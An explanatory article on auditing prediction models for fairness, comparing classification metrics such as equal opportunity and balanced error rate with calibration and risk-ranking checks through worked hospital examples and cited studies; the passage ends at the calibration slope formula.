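# Why fairness audits of prediction models need calibration and risk ranking as well as classification metrics

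## What does a fairness audit of a prediction model measure?

A prediction model uses recorded facts about a person to estimate how likely they are to have some outcome now or develop it later. Lenders use such models to estimate who will repay, courts to estimate who will reoffend, and doctors to estimate who is ill or will become ill. For example, European doctors use SCORE2 to estimate a patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. A model can work well for a population as a whole but badly for part of it. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* (Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) cites Dutch analyses in which SCORE2 performed worse for people of low socioeconomic status and for people of non-Dutch origin.

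A fairness audit is a systematic search for differences like these. The auditors split people into groups by sex, race, age, income or some other attribute, calculate the same performance measure for each group, and compare the results. Most measures require only each person's group, the model's output for that person, and the actual outcome. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) calls such measures "oblivious" because they don't depend on how the model arrived at its output or what its inputs mean. An auditor can therefore check a commercial model without seeing its code.

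Choosing the measure is harder. Gao, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *What is Fair?*, count more than two dozen definitions of fairness, most of them from outside the health literature. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) set out to catalogue the definitions in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* and found "wildly inconsistent terminology". The basic quantities therefore need careful explanation.

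### From characteristics to a score, and from a score to a decision

Let $X$ stand for a person's recorded characteristics and $Y$ for the outcome, with $Y=1$ if the person has it and $Y=0$ if not. The model is a function $f$. Its output $R=f(X)$, a number between 0 and 1, is the risk score, and its target is the true risk

$$P(Y=1\mid X),$$

the share of people with those characteristics who have the outcome.

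*Classification*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness and machine learning, illustrates the idea with diabetes. Body mass index already condenses height and weight into one number, and a doctor could treat everyone above 30 as at risk. A better score would use a lookup table to give the frequency of diabetes among people of a particular height and weight, such as 1.76 metres and 68 kilograms. With more than a handful of characteristics, most combinations occur once or never in the data, so a statistical or machine-learning method has to estimate the frequencies. Either way, the score describes the group of people who share it. Of five patients who score 0.2, one may develop diabetes, but the score doesn't indicate which one.

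A score is not yet a decision. The usual way to get one is to pick a threshold $t$ and flag everyone with $R\ge t$ for some action, such as a further test, a referral or a refusal of credit. Picking $t$ is a judgement about harms. Suppose that flagging a person who has the outcome brings a benefit $B$, and flagging a person who doesn't have it does a harm $H$. For someone with true risk $r$, flagging is worthwhile on average when $rB\ge(1-r)H$, so the break-even threshold satisfies

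$$\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{H}{B}.$$

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, apply this reasoning to ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Guidance often recommends 10% as the threshold for advanced instead of conservative surgery. The odds at 10% are 1 to 9, so a surgeon who uses that threshold accepts up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each woman with cancer who gets the operation she needs. Discussions with clinicians from several countries produced a range of reasonable thresholds, from 5% (up to nineteen unnecessary operations per necessary one) to 40% (up to three for every two). Any rate that an auditor calculates at a single threshold therefore depends on which threshold in that range someone chose.

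### The confusion matrix and its rates

Once a threshold has divided people into flagged and unflagged, and their outcomes are known, everyone falls into one of four cells. Statisticians call the resulting table a confusion matrix. Here is the one that Van Calster and colleagues give for ADNEX at the 10% threshold, from a validation study of 894 women:

| | Malignant tumour | Benign tumour | Total |
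|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (score of 10% or more) | 414 true positives (TP) | 164 false positives (FP) | 578 |
| Not flagged | 20 false negatives (FN) | 296 true negatives (TN) | 316 |
| Total | 434 | 460 | 894 |

The base rate, the share of people who have the outcome, is 434 out of 894, or 49%. Most fairness audits start from a few ratios of the four cells.

The **true positive rate** (TPR), which doctors call sensitivity, is the share of people with the outcome whom the model flags:

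$$\text{TPR}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}=\frac{414}{434}\approx 95\%.$$

The remaining 5%, the women with cancer whom the model missed, make up the false negative rate (FNR). The **false positive rate** (FPR) is the share of people without the outcome whom the model flags all the same:

$$\text{FPR}=\frac{FP}{FP+TN}=\frac{164}{460}\approx 36\%.$$

Both rates start from the true outcome, which nobody knows when the surgeon has to choose. The **positive predictive value** (PPV) starts from the flag instead, and gives the share of flagged people who turn out to have the outcome:

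$$\text{PPV}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP}=\frac{414}{578}\approx 72\%.$$

For a woman who has just learned that the model flagged her, this last figure is the relevant one.

Some auditors prefer to fold both kinds of error into one number, the **balanced error rate** (BER):

$$\text{BER}=\frac{\text{FPR}+\text{FNR}}{2}\approx\frac{0.357+0.046}{2}\approx 0.20.$$

The balanced error rate gives its two error rates equal weight, however many people each is based on. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, used it to measure how well someone could guess a person's group from the other data. They took a low error as a warning that a decision rule could treat the groups differently. Health research now also applies the rate to the predicted outcome itself. *Exploring Bias and Prediction Metrics to Characterise the Fairness of Machine Learning* (2024), a review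 of public health uses, recommends keeping it low and consistent across ethnic groups when screening for genetic disorders.

The word "positive" can be confusing because it doesn't always mean a good outcome. In hiring it usually does, and a false negative denies a job to someone who would have done it well. In predicting loan default, as *Classification* points out, the positive outcome is usually bad, so a false positive denies a loan to someone who would have repaid it. In most medical examples "positive" means ill, but being flagged brings help, so the person who goes without help is a false negative, as in hiring.

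### From rates to fairness criteria

To audit ADNEX for women before and after menopause, for example, an auditor would build a confusion matrix for each group and compare the rates. A fairness criterion requires a particular rate to be equal across groups. Here $\hat Y=1$ means that a person is flagged, $G$ is the person's group, and $a$ and $b$ are any two groups.

**Equal opportunity** is the requirement that the true positive rates match:

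$$P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=1,G=a)=P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=1,G=b).$$

Hardt and colleagues introduced equal opportunity with lending in mind. The criterion requires that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one whatever their group, but it doesn't restrict how the lender treats people who would default. Because the false negative rate is one minus the true positive rate, requiring equal false negative rates is equivalent, and some health papers define equal opportunity that way.

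**Equalized odds**, from the same paper, is stricter. It requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates:

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=y,G=a)=P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=y,G=b)\quad\text{for } y=0 \text{ and } y=1.$$

Hardt and colleagues tied both criteria to the true outcome to avoid a problem with an older criterion, demographic parity, which requires the model to flag the same share of every group. If the base rates differ, demographic parity rules out even a perfect model, one that flags everyone with the outcome and nobody else. A perfect model always satisfies equalized odds, so a developer can move towards equalized odds by predicting better. Hardt and colleagues also saw it as a way to shift the burden of poor prediction from the disadvantaged group to the decision maker, who can collect better data.

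**Predictive parity** is the requirement that a flag mean the same thing in every group, so that the positive predictive values match:

$$P(Y=1\mid\hat Y=1,G=a)=P(Y=1\mid\hat Y=1,G=b).$$

Gao and colleagues give examples of each criterion from medicine. One study of chest X-ray models compared false negative rates, because a false negative sent a sick patient away with a clean result. It found higher rates in several under-served groups, including Hispanic women. A study of rapid COVID-19 screening in emergency departments used equalized odds, because missed infections left patients without adequate monitoring and false alarms led to unnecessary tests. The example for predictive parity is hospital readmission, where a lower predictive value for elderly patients would mean more unnecessary interventions for them. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) notes that these criteria generally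 conflict, so an auditor can't demand all of them at once.

No real model meets any of these requirements exactly, so auditors report the size of the gap. *Fairmetrics* (2025), a package for the statistical language R, prints each rate for each group together with the difference, the ratio and a confidence interval. A difference counts as statistically significant if its interval excludes zero, and a ratio if its interval excludes one. For equalized odds there are two gaps to report, and one common summary keeps the larger. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, a recent audit procedure for clinical models, define it as

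$$\max\big(|\text{TPR}_a-\text{TPR}_b|,\ |\text{FPR}_a-\text{FPR}_b|\big).$$

A value of 0.10 could therefore mean that one group has ten more missed cases per hundred ill people, or ten more false alarms per hundred healthy people, and readers can't tell which from the summary alone.

### Measures that need no threshold

All the measures so far treat a score just above the threshold the same as a score of 0.99. Other measures use the scores themselves.

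A score is **calibrated** if, among people who receive the score $r$, a share $r$ have the outcome: a 30% risk should come true about 30% of the time. Calibration by group requires this within every group separately,

$$P(Y=1\mid R=r,G=g)=r\quad\text{for every score } r \text{ and group } g.$$

**Discriminative ability** is how well the scores separate people with the outcome from people without it. The term can be confusing in a fairness audit, and Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023) stress in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* that it has nothing to do with unfair discrimination.

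The **ROC curve** shows discriminative ability by plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under it, the **AUC**, is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. ADNEX reached 0.91 in the validation study.

A model can be perfectly calibrated for a group and have no discriminative ability within it. Petersen and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns every member of a group that group's base rate, so it cannot distinguish higher-risk members from lower-risk ones.

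### What people do with the score

Much of the fairness literature assumes that a score becomes a decision at a fixed threshold, which is sometimes true. Roy and colleagues, for example, describe hospitals that score patients shortly before discharge and enrol those with high scores in extra support: early follow-up appointments, home nursing and remote monitoring. Patients the model misses go home without that support, perhaps with an unrecognised infection, while those it flags unnecessarily take up scarce nursing time. Roy and colleagues want auditors to compare false negative rates, because missing a patient is the worse harm and patients with poor housing or no transport are the most likely to suffer it.

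For sepsis alerts, Roy and colleagues also give priority to missed cases, but with the alarm rate held fixed. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and in septic shock each hour of delay before effective treatment is associated with an average fall in survival of about 7.6%. Too many false alarms are also harmful, because staff start to ignore the alerts. These arguments are based on how the decisions work, not on new patient data, and Roy and colleagues tested their audit procedure only on synthetic records. The arguments seem sound within those limits, though a hospital with very few home nurses might reasonably give more weight to false positives at discharge.

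In other settings there is no fixed threshold, and a person weighs the score with everything else. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) describes legal and medical scores as an input for a human expert who makes the overall decision. Doctors in intensive care may look at a patient's predicted risk of death when they decide whether to step up treatment, or when to talk with the family about the goals of treatment. The whole range of the score matters here, because a doctor may act differently on a risk of 10% than on one of 40%, though a threshold of 50% would put both patients in the same cell of the confusion matrix. Overestimates also matter more than they do for a sepsis alert, because they can prompt a premature end-of-life conversation about a patient who would have survived. Roy and colleagues add that the intensity of treatment at the end of life already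 varies with race, so a higher false positive rate in one group would make an existing difference worse.

Scores are also used to rank people when there are fewer places than candidates, as in medical triage. The threshold then falls wherever the places run out. Petersen and colleagues note that the amount of a resource is often unknown in advance and can change, so an audit at one threshold may describe a situation that never recurs. The order of two patients doesn't matter if both get a bed, but ranking errors near the threshold do harm because an ill patient whose score is too low can lose the bed to a healthier one, who may belong to another group.

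The choice of measure can change the verdict on a model. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (2026), a study of mortality prediction using hospital records from a single health system, compared several ways of making a model fairer. The assessment of the same intervention could differ depending on whether it was based on overall accuracy, AUC, the true positive rate or the false positive rate. The study did not name a best method, because recommending one for real use would require a clinically meaningful threshold or explicit costs for false positives and false negatives. This caution is appropriate, and it applies equally to audits of finished models.

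### A worked example with two groups

To compare the measures on the same people, suppose a hospital uses a model to predict which patients will develop an illness within a year, and offers a prevention programme to everyone who scores at least 0.3. By the break-even formula, this threshold means the hospital accepts up to seven needless offers for every three to patients who would have fallen ill.

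The hospital serves two groups, A and B, with 1,000 people in each. To keep the arithmetic simple, the model gives only three scores. In each group, 500 people score 0.1, 300 score 0.2 and 200 score 0.4. People in group A fall ill exactly as often as their scores predict, while people in group B fall ill twice as often as predicted.

| Score | People in each group | Flagged at 0.3? | Cases in group A | True risk in group A | Cases in group B | True risk in group B |
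|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 500 | No | 50 | 10% | 100 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 300 | No | 60 | 20% | 120 | 40% |
| 0.4 | 200 | Yes | 80 | 40% | 160 | 80% |
| All | 1,000 | 200 people | 190 | 19% | 380 | 38% |

The factor of two keeps the arithmetic simple, but real models do make errors in this direction. Research cited by Chakradeo and colleagues found that the Framingham Offspring Risk Score, which predicts type 2 diabetes, systematically underestimated risk for non-Hispanic Black people and overestimated it for non-Hispanic White people. The hypothetical example treats the counts as the true frequencies in each group, whereas counts from a sample of 1,000 real patients would vary by chance.

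## What can equal opportunity or balanced error rate hide?

The hospital's model flags 80 of the 190 people in group A who fall ill and 160 of the 380 in group B. Both fractions come to 42.1%, so equal opportunity holds exactly. The false positive rates differ, and so do the balanced error rates:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases flagged | 80 of 190 | 160 of 380 |
| True positive rate | 42.1% | 42.1% |
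| Healthy people flagged | 120 of 810 | 40 of 620 |
| False positive rate | 14.8% | 6.5% |
| Balanced error rate | 36.4% | 32.2% |

An auditor who checks only equal opportunity will report a gap of zero. An auditor who uses the balanced error rate instead will find a gap of about four points and conclude that the model works slightly better for group B.

Group B is much worse off. The model gives 300 of its members a score of 0.2, but their true risk is 40%. The hospital offers its programme to everyone in group A with that risk and to none of these 300 people, 120 of whom will fall ill. Including them would mean 180 needless offers, or 4.5 for every three useful ones. The hospital accepts up to seven for every three, so by its own standard it should offer all 300 a place.

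### Why the true positive rate doesn't change

Let $n_s$ be the number of people in a group with score $s$, and $p_s$ the share of them who fall ill. With a threshold $t$,

$$\text{TPR}=\frac{\sum_{s\ge t} n_s\,p_s}{\sum_{s} n_s\,p_s}.$$

Multiplying every $p_s$ by the same factor multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of the true positive rate, so the factor cancels. In group B the factor is 2. If it were 2.5, every flagged person in the group would fall ill, but the true positive rate would still be 42.1%. The rate depends on how a group's cases are distributed across the scores, and understating the whole group's risk proportionally doesn't change that distribution. Real models' errors are rarely exactly proportional, but a roughly proportional error will still produce only a small gap in true positive rates.

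The false positive rate does differ between the groups, but in a misleading direction. Because group B has more illness at every score, only 40 of its 200 flagged members stay healthy, compared with 120 in group A. The difference in the total number of healthy people is proportionally much smaller, with 620 in group B and 810 in group A. Group B's false positive rate is therefore low because the model underestimates its risk. An equalized odds audit would show the gap of 8.4 points, and most readers would conclude that the model is unfair to group A.

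Predictive parity is more informative here. The positive predictive value is 40% in group A and 80% in group B, which suggests that people in group B have to be sicker to get an offer. A calibration check would show the same fault directly.

### What averaging two error rates conceals

The balanced error rate averages the miss rate and the false alarm rate, so it can be the same for two groups even when both rates differ. Suppose a model misses 10% of the cases in one group and raises false alarms for 30% of the healthy people, while in another group it misses 30% of the cases and raises false alarms for 10% of the healthy people. The balanced error rate is 20% in both groups. If each group has 1,000 members and a base rate of 20%, the first has 20 missed cases and 240 false alarms, and the second has 60 missed cases and 80 false alarms.

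Which group is worse off depends on how harmful a missed case is compared with a false alarm. At the hospital's threshold of 0.3, a missed case counts as much as 2.3 false alarms, so the total harm is equivalent to 287 false alarms in the first group and 220 in the second. At the threshold of 0.1 that surgeons often use with ADNEX, a missed case counts as much as nine false alarms, and the second group is worse off, with the equivalent of 620 false alarms compared with 420 in the first.

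Averaging the two error rates also gives missed cases a weight that nobody chose. Group A has 810 healthy people and 190 cases, so one more missed case raises its balanced error rate as much as 4.3 more false alarms would. In group B, one more missed case counts as much as 1.6 more false alarms. The hospital counts a missed case as 2.3 false alarms for everyone, so comparing the two balanced error rates applies a different weight to each group, and neither weight matches the hospital's.

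The Youden index is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, so it carries the same information as the balanced error rate. Van Calster and colleagues object that choosing a threshold to maximise it treats the two rates as equally important, which they consider almost never right in medicine. Choosing the threshold this way also implies that the best threshold equals the base rate.

Inaccurate scores can therefore give a lower balanced error rate than accurate ones. Group A's scores are exactly right and give a balanced error rate of 36.4%. A model that exaggerated every risk in the group by 60% would turn a score of 0.2 into 0.32, flag 500 people instead of 200, and lower the balanced error rate to 35.4%. Statisticians call a measure improper if the correct probabilities don't give the best expected result. Van Calster and colleagues describe all the usual classification measures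 as improper at clinically relevant thresholds, unless the threshold is 0.5 or equals the base rate.

### One threshold out of many

Equal rates at one threshold don't guarantee equal rates at another. Suppose the hospital also serves a group C, whose 1,000 members have the same spread of scores as group A and the same total of 190 cases. In both groups, 80 of the cases score 0.4. Of the other 110, 70 score 0.1 and 40 score 0.2 in group C, compared with 50 and 60 in group A. At a threshold of 0.3, the two groups have identical true positive rates, false positive rates and balanced error rates, so even equalized odds holds.

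Then the hospital finds money to expand the programme and lowers the threshold from 0.3 to 0.15. The programme now reaches 140 of the 190 cases in group A (74%) but only 120 of the 190 in group C (63%), although the model and the patients have not changed. The model was always poor at separating low-risk from moderate-risk members of group C, but an audit at 0.3 doesn't show this because it counts both as below the threshold.

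Changes like this are common because budgets and guidelines are often revised. Petersen and colleagues add that any measure taken at a threshold depends on an assumption about the relative harm of false positives and false negatives, which the auditor may not know. Hardt and colleagues defined a version of equalized odds for scores, which requires that among people with the same outcome, scores have the same distribution in every group. A model that meets this condition satisfies equalized odds at every threshold. But auditors usually test only one, and a 2025 review by Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, *Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI*, found that the clinical literature relies too heavily on measures taken at a single threshold.

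### Why a perfect model can have unequal error rates

Suppose the hospital repairs its model so that everyone in groups A and B gets a score equal to their true risk, and keeps the threshold at 0.3. Nothing changes for group A. In group B, the 300 overlooked people move from 0.2 to 0.4 and receive offers. The group's true positive rate rises to 280 out of 380, or 73.7%, and its false positive rate to 220 out of 620, or 35.5%. The hospital now applies the same risk threshold to everyone, using the best scores its records allow. The equal opportunity gap was zero when the model underestimated risk in group B, but it is now 32 points.

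Economists and statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality. The margin is the decision threshold, and whether a decision maker holds everyone to the same standard depends on what happens to people at that threshold. Error rates are averages that also include people far from the threshold, so two groups with different distributions of true risk will usually have different error rates even under the same standard.

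The problem first came up in tests for human discrimination. The economist Gary Becker proposed the outcome test, which compares how often decisions succeed for different groups. If police searches of one group turn up contraband less often than searches of another, the police are probably searching the first group on weaker evidence. The success rate of searches is their positive predictive value.

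*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives a simple case where the outcome test fails. White drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and Black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers search anyone whose chance is at least 10%. Their searches succeed 75% of the time with white drivers and 50% with Black drivers, which looks like bias against Black drivers even though officers apply the same standard to both groups.

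A second example is more worrying for auditors because the same search results could reflect discrimination against either group. Police search 71% of red drivers and find contraband in 39% of those searches, compared with 64% and 44% for blue drivers. Simoiu and colleagues show that these figures are consistent with police searching red drivers at a 30% risk of carrying contraband and blue drivers at 35%, which discriminates against red drivers. The figures are also consistent with thresholds of 30% for red drivers and 25% for blue drivers, which discriminate against blue drivers. Which explanation is right depends on how risk is distributed among blue drivers.

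Simoiu and colleagues then looked for the problem in 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina. They built a statistical model that estimates the distribution of risk and the search threshold together, and inferred average thresholds of 15% for white drivers, 13% for Asian drivers, 7% for Black drivers and 6% for Hispanic drivers. In Raleigh, searches of Black drivers succeeded more often than searches of white drivers (16% against 13%), which the outcome test would treat as a sign of bias against white drivers. But the inferred thresholds were 6% for Black drivers and 9% for white drivers, which suggests bias against Black drivers. The thresholds are estimates that depend on assumptions about the shape of the risk distributions, and Simoiu and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to be sure which test is right about Raleigh. They give a plausible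 explanation for the high success rate, which is that stops of Black drivers were three times as likely to lead to a search because an officer had seen suspected contraband.

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) applied the argument to risk scores. For a given set of characteristics, outcome and threshold, the distribution of true risk determines every rate in the confusion matrix. A later version (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with data on diabetes in about 15,000 American adults. Diabetes is more common among Asian Americans (11%) than among white Americans (9%). If doctors screen everyone with a risk of at least 1.5%, the false positive rate is 79% for Asian Americans and 67% for white Americans. This policy treats neither group unfairly, at least if 1.5% is the right threshold for both.

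Corbett-Davies and colleagues also prove that, for almost every combination of group risk distributions, no policy that makes the best decision for each person has equal false positive rates across groups. "Almost every" is a technical term here, but it roughly means that any exceptions are coincidences that a tiny change in the risks would undo.

The problem can arise even when base rates are equal. Suppose another group has the same 19% base rate as group A, but the recorded data don't help predict which of its members will fall ill. The best available model gives all of them a score of 0.19. The hospital flags none of them at a threshold of 0.3, so the group's true positive rate is zero. Infra-marginality doesn't justify every such gap, because the hospital might have been able to collect better information about the group, and its failure to do so might well be unfair.

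*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) works out when to expect gaps in true and false positive rates between groups. It considers six ways in which groups can differ, for instance in their characteristics, in how those characteristics lead to illness, or in the signs illness produces. Equal rates follow in only one of the six, where the illness is more common in one group but produces the same signs in every group, and only if the model doesn't use group membership. Even then, equal rates are poor evidence that the model is good, because any model that doesn't use group membership would have them, including a useless one.

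Their argument assumes representative data, unbiased records of the outcome, and a setting where accurate prediction for each group is the right goal. They suggest that auditors still compare groups but add a step: reweight the whole population so that, for example, its mix of characteristics matches that of the group in question, then check whether the gap remains. If the gap disappears, the difference in mix explains it. However, a model that fits badly can also pass this check.

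### The case for classification metrics

Critics of these metrics judge a decision by what the decision maker knew at the time, but someone harmed by an error may reasonably judge it by the result. A person in group A who is going to fall ill may take no comfort in the hospital applying the same standard to everyone, because under the repaired model they have a 42% chance of an offer, compared with 74% for a person in group B who is going to fall ill.

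The disagreement is sharpest in criminal justice. Journalists at ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants than for white defendants in Broward County, Florida. Corbett-Davies and Goel reply that the base rates differ, since police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. They accept that rearrest is an imperfect record of reoffending and that past discrimination helped to produce the difference, but they think it misleading to call a model unfair for accurately identifying existing patterns. Someone who favours equal error rates can accept all these statistics and still object that Black defendants who would not have reoffended bear more of the harm from mistakes. Statistics can't settle this, because the two sides disagree about whether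 fairness requires equal standards or an equal share of the mistakes.

Error rates are also easier to check in practice than the alternative their critics propose. To check whether everyone faces the same standard of true risk, an auditor has to know the true risk, which in practice means trusting another model. The North Carolina thresholds, for example, came from such a model. Error rates are calculated by counting people, so anyone with the outcomes can check them.

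Error rate criteria are also easy to explain, since most people can understand "the model misses more sick women than sick men". This may be why they have attracted legislators. A 2019 Idaho bill would have required pretrial risk tools to have equal error rates across groups, but it did not pass.

Some evidence also suggests that people's default idea of fairness is equal performance. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people to rate hypothetical cancer prediction models for two racial groups. Participants preferred models with equal accuracy when they had no information about differences between the groups, or were told that separate models for each group were equally accurate. But when the separate models differed in accuracy, participants tended to rate a joint model that kept the difference as fairer. The participants came largely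 from computer science mailing lists, graduate dormitories and data science groups, so they may not represent the public.

Hardt and colleagues hoped that equal error rates would also push decision makers to collect better data, but Corbett-Davies and Goel doubt that equal false positive rates would do this. Using the Broward County data, they estimated each defendant's risk of violent reoffending and assumed that a judge would detain anyone above 25%. The false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants, even though the predictions were about equally good for both groups (AUC of 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants). They then made the scores for Black defendants less accurate by grouping low-risk and high-risk people together and giving them all the average score. This lowered the false positive rate for Black defendants, which matched the rate for white defendants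 when the AUC had fallen to 0.57, barely better than guessing.

They also describe how the false positive rate for Black defendants could fall without any change to the model. If prosecutors began charging more Black people with minor drug offences, and courts released these low-risk defendants before trial, more Black defendants would be counted as not having the outcome. The rate would then fall even though the policy had harmed Black defendants.

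These are good reasons not to use the false positive rate alone. They are weaker reasons to reject equalized odds, because the degraded scores would also have flagged fewer of the people who did reoffend, and an auditor who checked both rates would probably have noticed. Better prediction may also make standards more equal. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) proves that, when the data meet certain conditions and the threshold is fixed, a more accurate classifier comes closer, within a margin, to applying a single threshold of true risk to everyone.

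Classification metrics are most useful where a computer applies a fixed threshold and no person ever sees the score, as when a lender's system automatically rejects everyone above a certain risk of default. If scores of 0.5 and 0.9 both lead to rejection, the difference doesn't affect applicants, so the rates at that threshold describe most of what the model does to them. An auditor still needs to compare the risks of the people on either side of the threshold. The hospital's offers were also automatic, and it overlooked 300 people even though its true positive rates were equal.

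## What do calibration checks add?

Calibration checks compare predicted risks with outcomes, so they can reveal the fault in the hospital's model that the true positive rate did not show. The simplest check compares the average predicted risk with the average outcome, and the most detailed ones search for small sets of patients whose predicted risks are wrong.

### Comparing averages

Calibration-in-the-large compares a group's mean predicted risk with the share of its members who have the outcome. In both group A and group B, the mean predicted risk is

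$$\frac{500\times0.1+300\times0.2+200\times0.4}{1000}=0.19.$$

In group A, 19% of people fall ill, so the averages match. In group B, 38% do. Auditors often report the ratio of observed to expected cases, where the expected number is the sum of the scores $r_i$:

$$\text{O:E}=\frac{\sum_i y_i}{\sum_i r_i}=\frac{380}{190}=2.$$

A ratio above 1 means that the model underestimates the group's risk, and a ratio below 1 means that it overestimates it.

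An auditor who skips this check can miss that a whole group is systematically undertreated or overtreated. In group B, the error excludes 300 people from the prevention programme. Wrong averages can also do harm when nobody applies a threshold. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a model that predicts whether fertility treatment will lead to a birth. If it strongly overestimates the chances, it gives false hope to couples already going through a stressful experience.

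Some auditors report the difference between the averages instead of the ratio. Coombs, Orlando and colleagues (2022), in *A machine learning framework supporting prospective clinical decisions*, did this for a model that predicts whether a cancer patient will visit an emergency department within 60 days. The mean prediction was half a percentage point too high for white patients and 6.4 points too low for Black patients (95% confidence interval from 13.4 points too low to 1.1 points too high). Because every group's interval included zero, Coombs and colleagues concluded that the model appeared to be largely calibrated across groups. That conclusion is generous, since only about 10% of all encounters led to an emergency visit, and an error of six points would be large. Black patients made up about 1% of the sample, which is too few to show whether the model seriously underestimated their risk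 or didn't underestimate it.

Statisticians also measure the average error on the scale of log odds, $\text{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. They fit the logistic regression

$$\text{logit}\,P(Y=1\mid R)=a+\text{logit}(R),$$

in which $a$, the **calibration intercept**, is the only unknown. It shifts everyone's log odds by the same amount until the average prediction matches the observed rate. An intercept of 0 is ideal, a positive one means that the model underestimates risk, and a negative one means that it overestimates risk. Group B's intercept is about 1.07, so its members' odds of illness are about $e^{1.07}\approx2.9$ times what their scores imply. For the ovarian tumour model ADNEX, Van Calster and colleagues report an intercept of 0.81 and an O:E ratio of 1.23. They consider the ratio more intuitive, and "23% more cancers than predicted" is certainly easier to explain to a surgeon.

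### Averages by group in a hospital mortality model

In *Peeking into a black box*, Röösli, Bozkurt and Hernandez-Boussard (2022) used calibration-in-the-large to check a neural network that uses data from a patient's first 48 hours in intensive care to predict whether the patient will die in hospital. Its developers had trained it on MIMIC-III, a public database of records from a Boston hospital, as a benchmark for other researchers, who had used it several dozen times without reporting any fairness checks.

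Röösli and colleagues tested the model on other patients from the Boston data, then on 6,407 intensive care stays at Stanford, and finally retrained it on Stanford data and tested it there again. Each time, they compared average predicted and observed mortality by sex, ethnicity and type of health insurance.

In Boston, the model predicted 10.4% mortality and 11.6% of patients died, an observed-to-expected (O:E) ratio of about 1.1. Its average prediction was most accurate for patients with private insurance. It significantly underestimated risk for patients on Medicare, the public programme mainly for people over 65, and slightly overestimated it for patients on Medicaid, the programme for people with low incomes. It also overestimated risk for Hispanic patients.

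At Stanford, the same model predicted 7.0% mortality but 10.2% of patients died, so the ratio of observed to predicted deaths rose to nearly 1.5. The AUC fell only from 0.86 to 0.83. Auditors who checked only risk ranking would have concluded that the model still performed fairly well, although it predicted almost a third fewer deaths than occurred. The underestimate was again large for Medicare patients, and it was worse for women than for men. Retraining helped only slightly, and the model still underestimated risk in every group.

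Röösli and colleagues also found that, at the same level of predicted risk, Medicare patients scored about one point higher on the Charlson index, a standard measure of how many serious conditions a patient has. This is consistent with the model underestimating their risk, though the index doesn't measure mortality directly. If a hospital used the model to allocate care, older patients could miss treatment they needed to survive.

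The retrained model had its best average calibration among Black patients, but it was also much worse at separating high-risk from low-risk patients in that group than in any other. Röösli and colleagues compared averages because they suit small groups better than calibration curves do, but they warn that errors in different directions "can simply average out". Their curve for all Boston patients together shows some opposing errors, with risk slightly underestimated for low-risk patients and overestimated for high-risk ones. They did not draw a curve for each group, so the accurate average for privately insured patients could hide a similar pattern.

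### When the average is right but the scores are wrong

Suppose the hospital also serves a group D, with 1,000 members and the same spread of scores as the other groups. In group D, 80 of the 500 people who score 0.1 fall ill, as do 60 of the 300 who score 0.2 and 50 of the 200 who score 0.4. The table shows how often people with each score fall ill. It includes group C, which had the same error rates as group A at a threshold of 0.3 but not at 0.15.

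| Score | People in each group | Group A | Group B | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 500 | 10% | 20% | 14% | 16% |
| 0.2 | 300 | 20% | 40% | 13% | 20% |
| 0.4 | 200 | 40% | 80% | 40% | 25% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 19% | 38% | 19% | 19% |

In group D, mean predicted risk and observed risk are both 19%. The O:E ratio is 1 and the calibration intercept is 0, so the model passes any check of averages in this group. But people who score 0.4 fall ill only 25% of the time, and people who score 0.1 fall ill 16% of the time. The model predicts 30 cases too many among those who score 0.4 and 30 too few among those who score 0.1, so the errors cancel in the group's average.

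An auditor who checks only the average will miss these misjudged high-risk and low-risk people. At the threshold of 0.3, the hospital makes 200 offers in group D, 50 to people who would have fallen ill and 150 to people who would not. That is nine needless offers for every three useful ones, when the hospital accepts at most seven. By the hospital's own standard, group D would be better off with no offers. If the hospital lowers the threshold to 0.15, the harm falls on the people who score 0.1. Their true risk of 16% now qualifies them for a place, but none of them gets one, and 80 will fall ill.

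The true positive rate does reveal a problem here, because it is 26% in group D and 42% in group A. But accurate scores could also produce a gap like that, an effect called infra-marginality, and the rate doesn't identify which scores are wrong.

### Calibration slope

The **calibration slope** $b$ measures whether a model's predictions are too spread out or too close together. It comes from a second logistic regression, which estimates the coefficient that the first one fixed at 1:

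$$\text{logit}\,P(Y=1\mid R)=a'+b\,\text{logit}(R).$$

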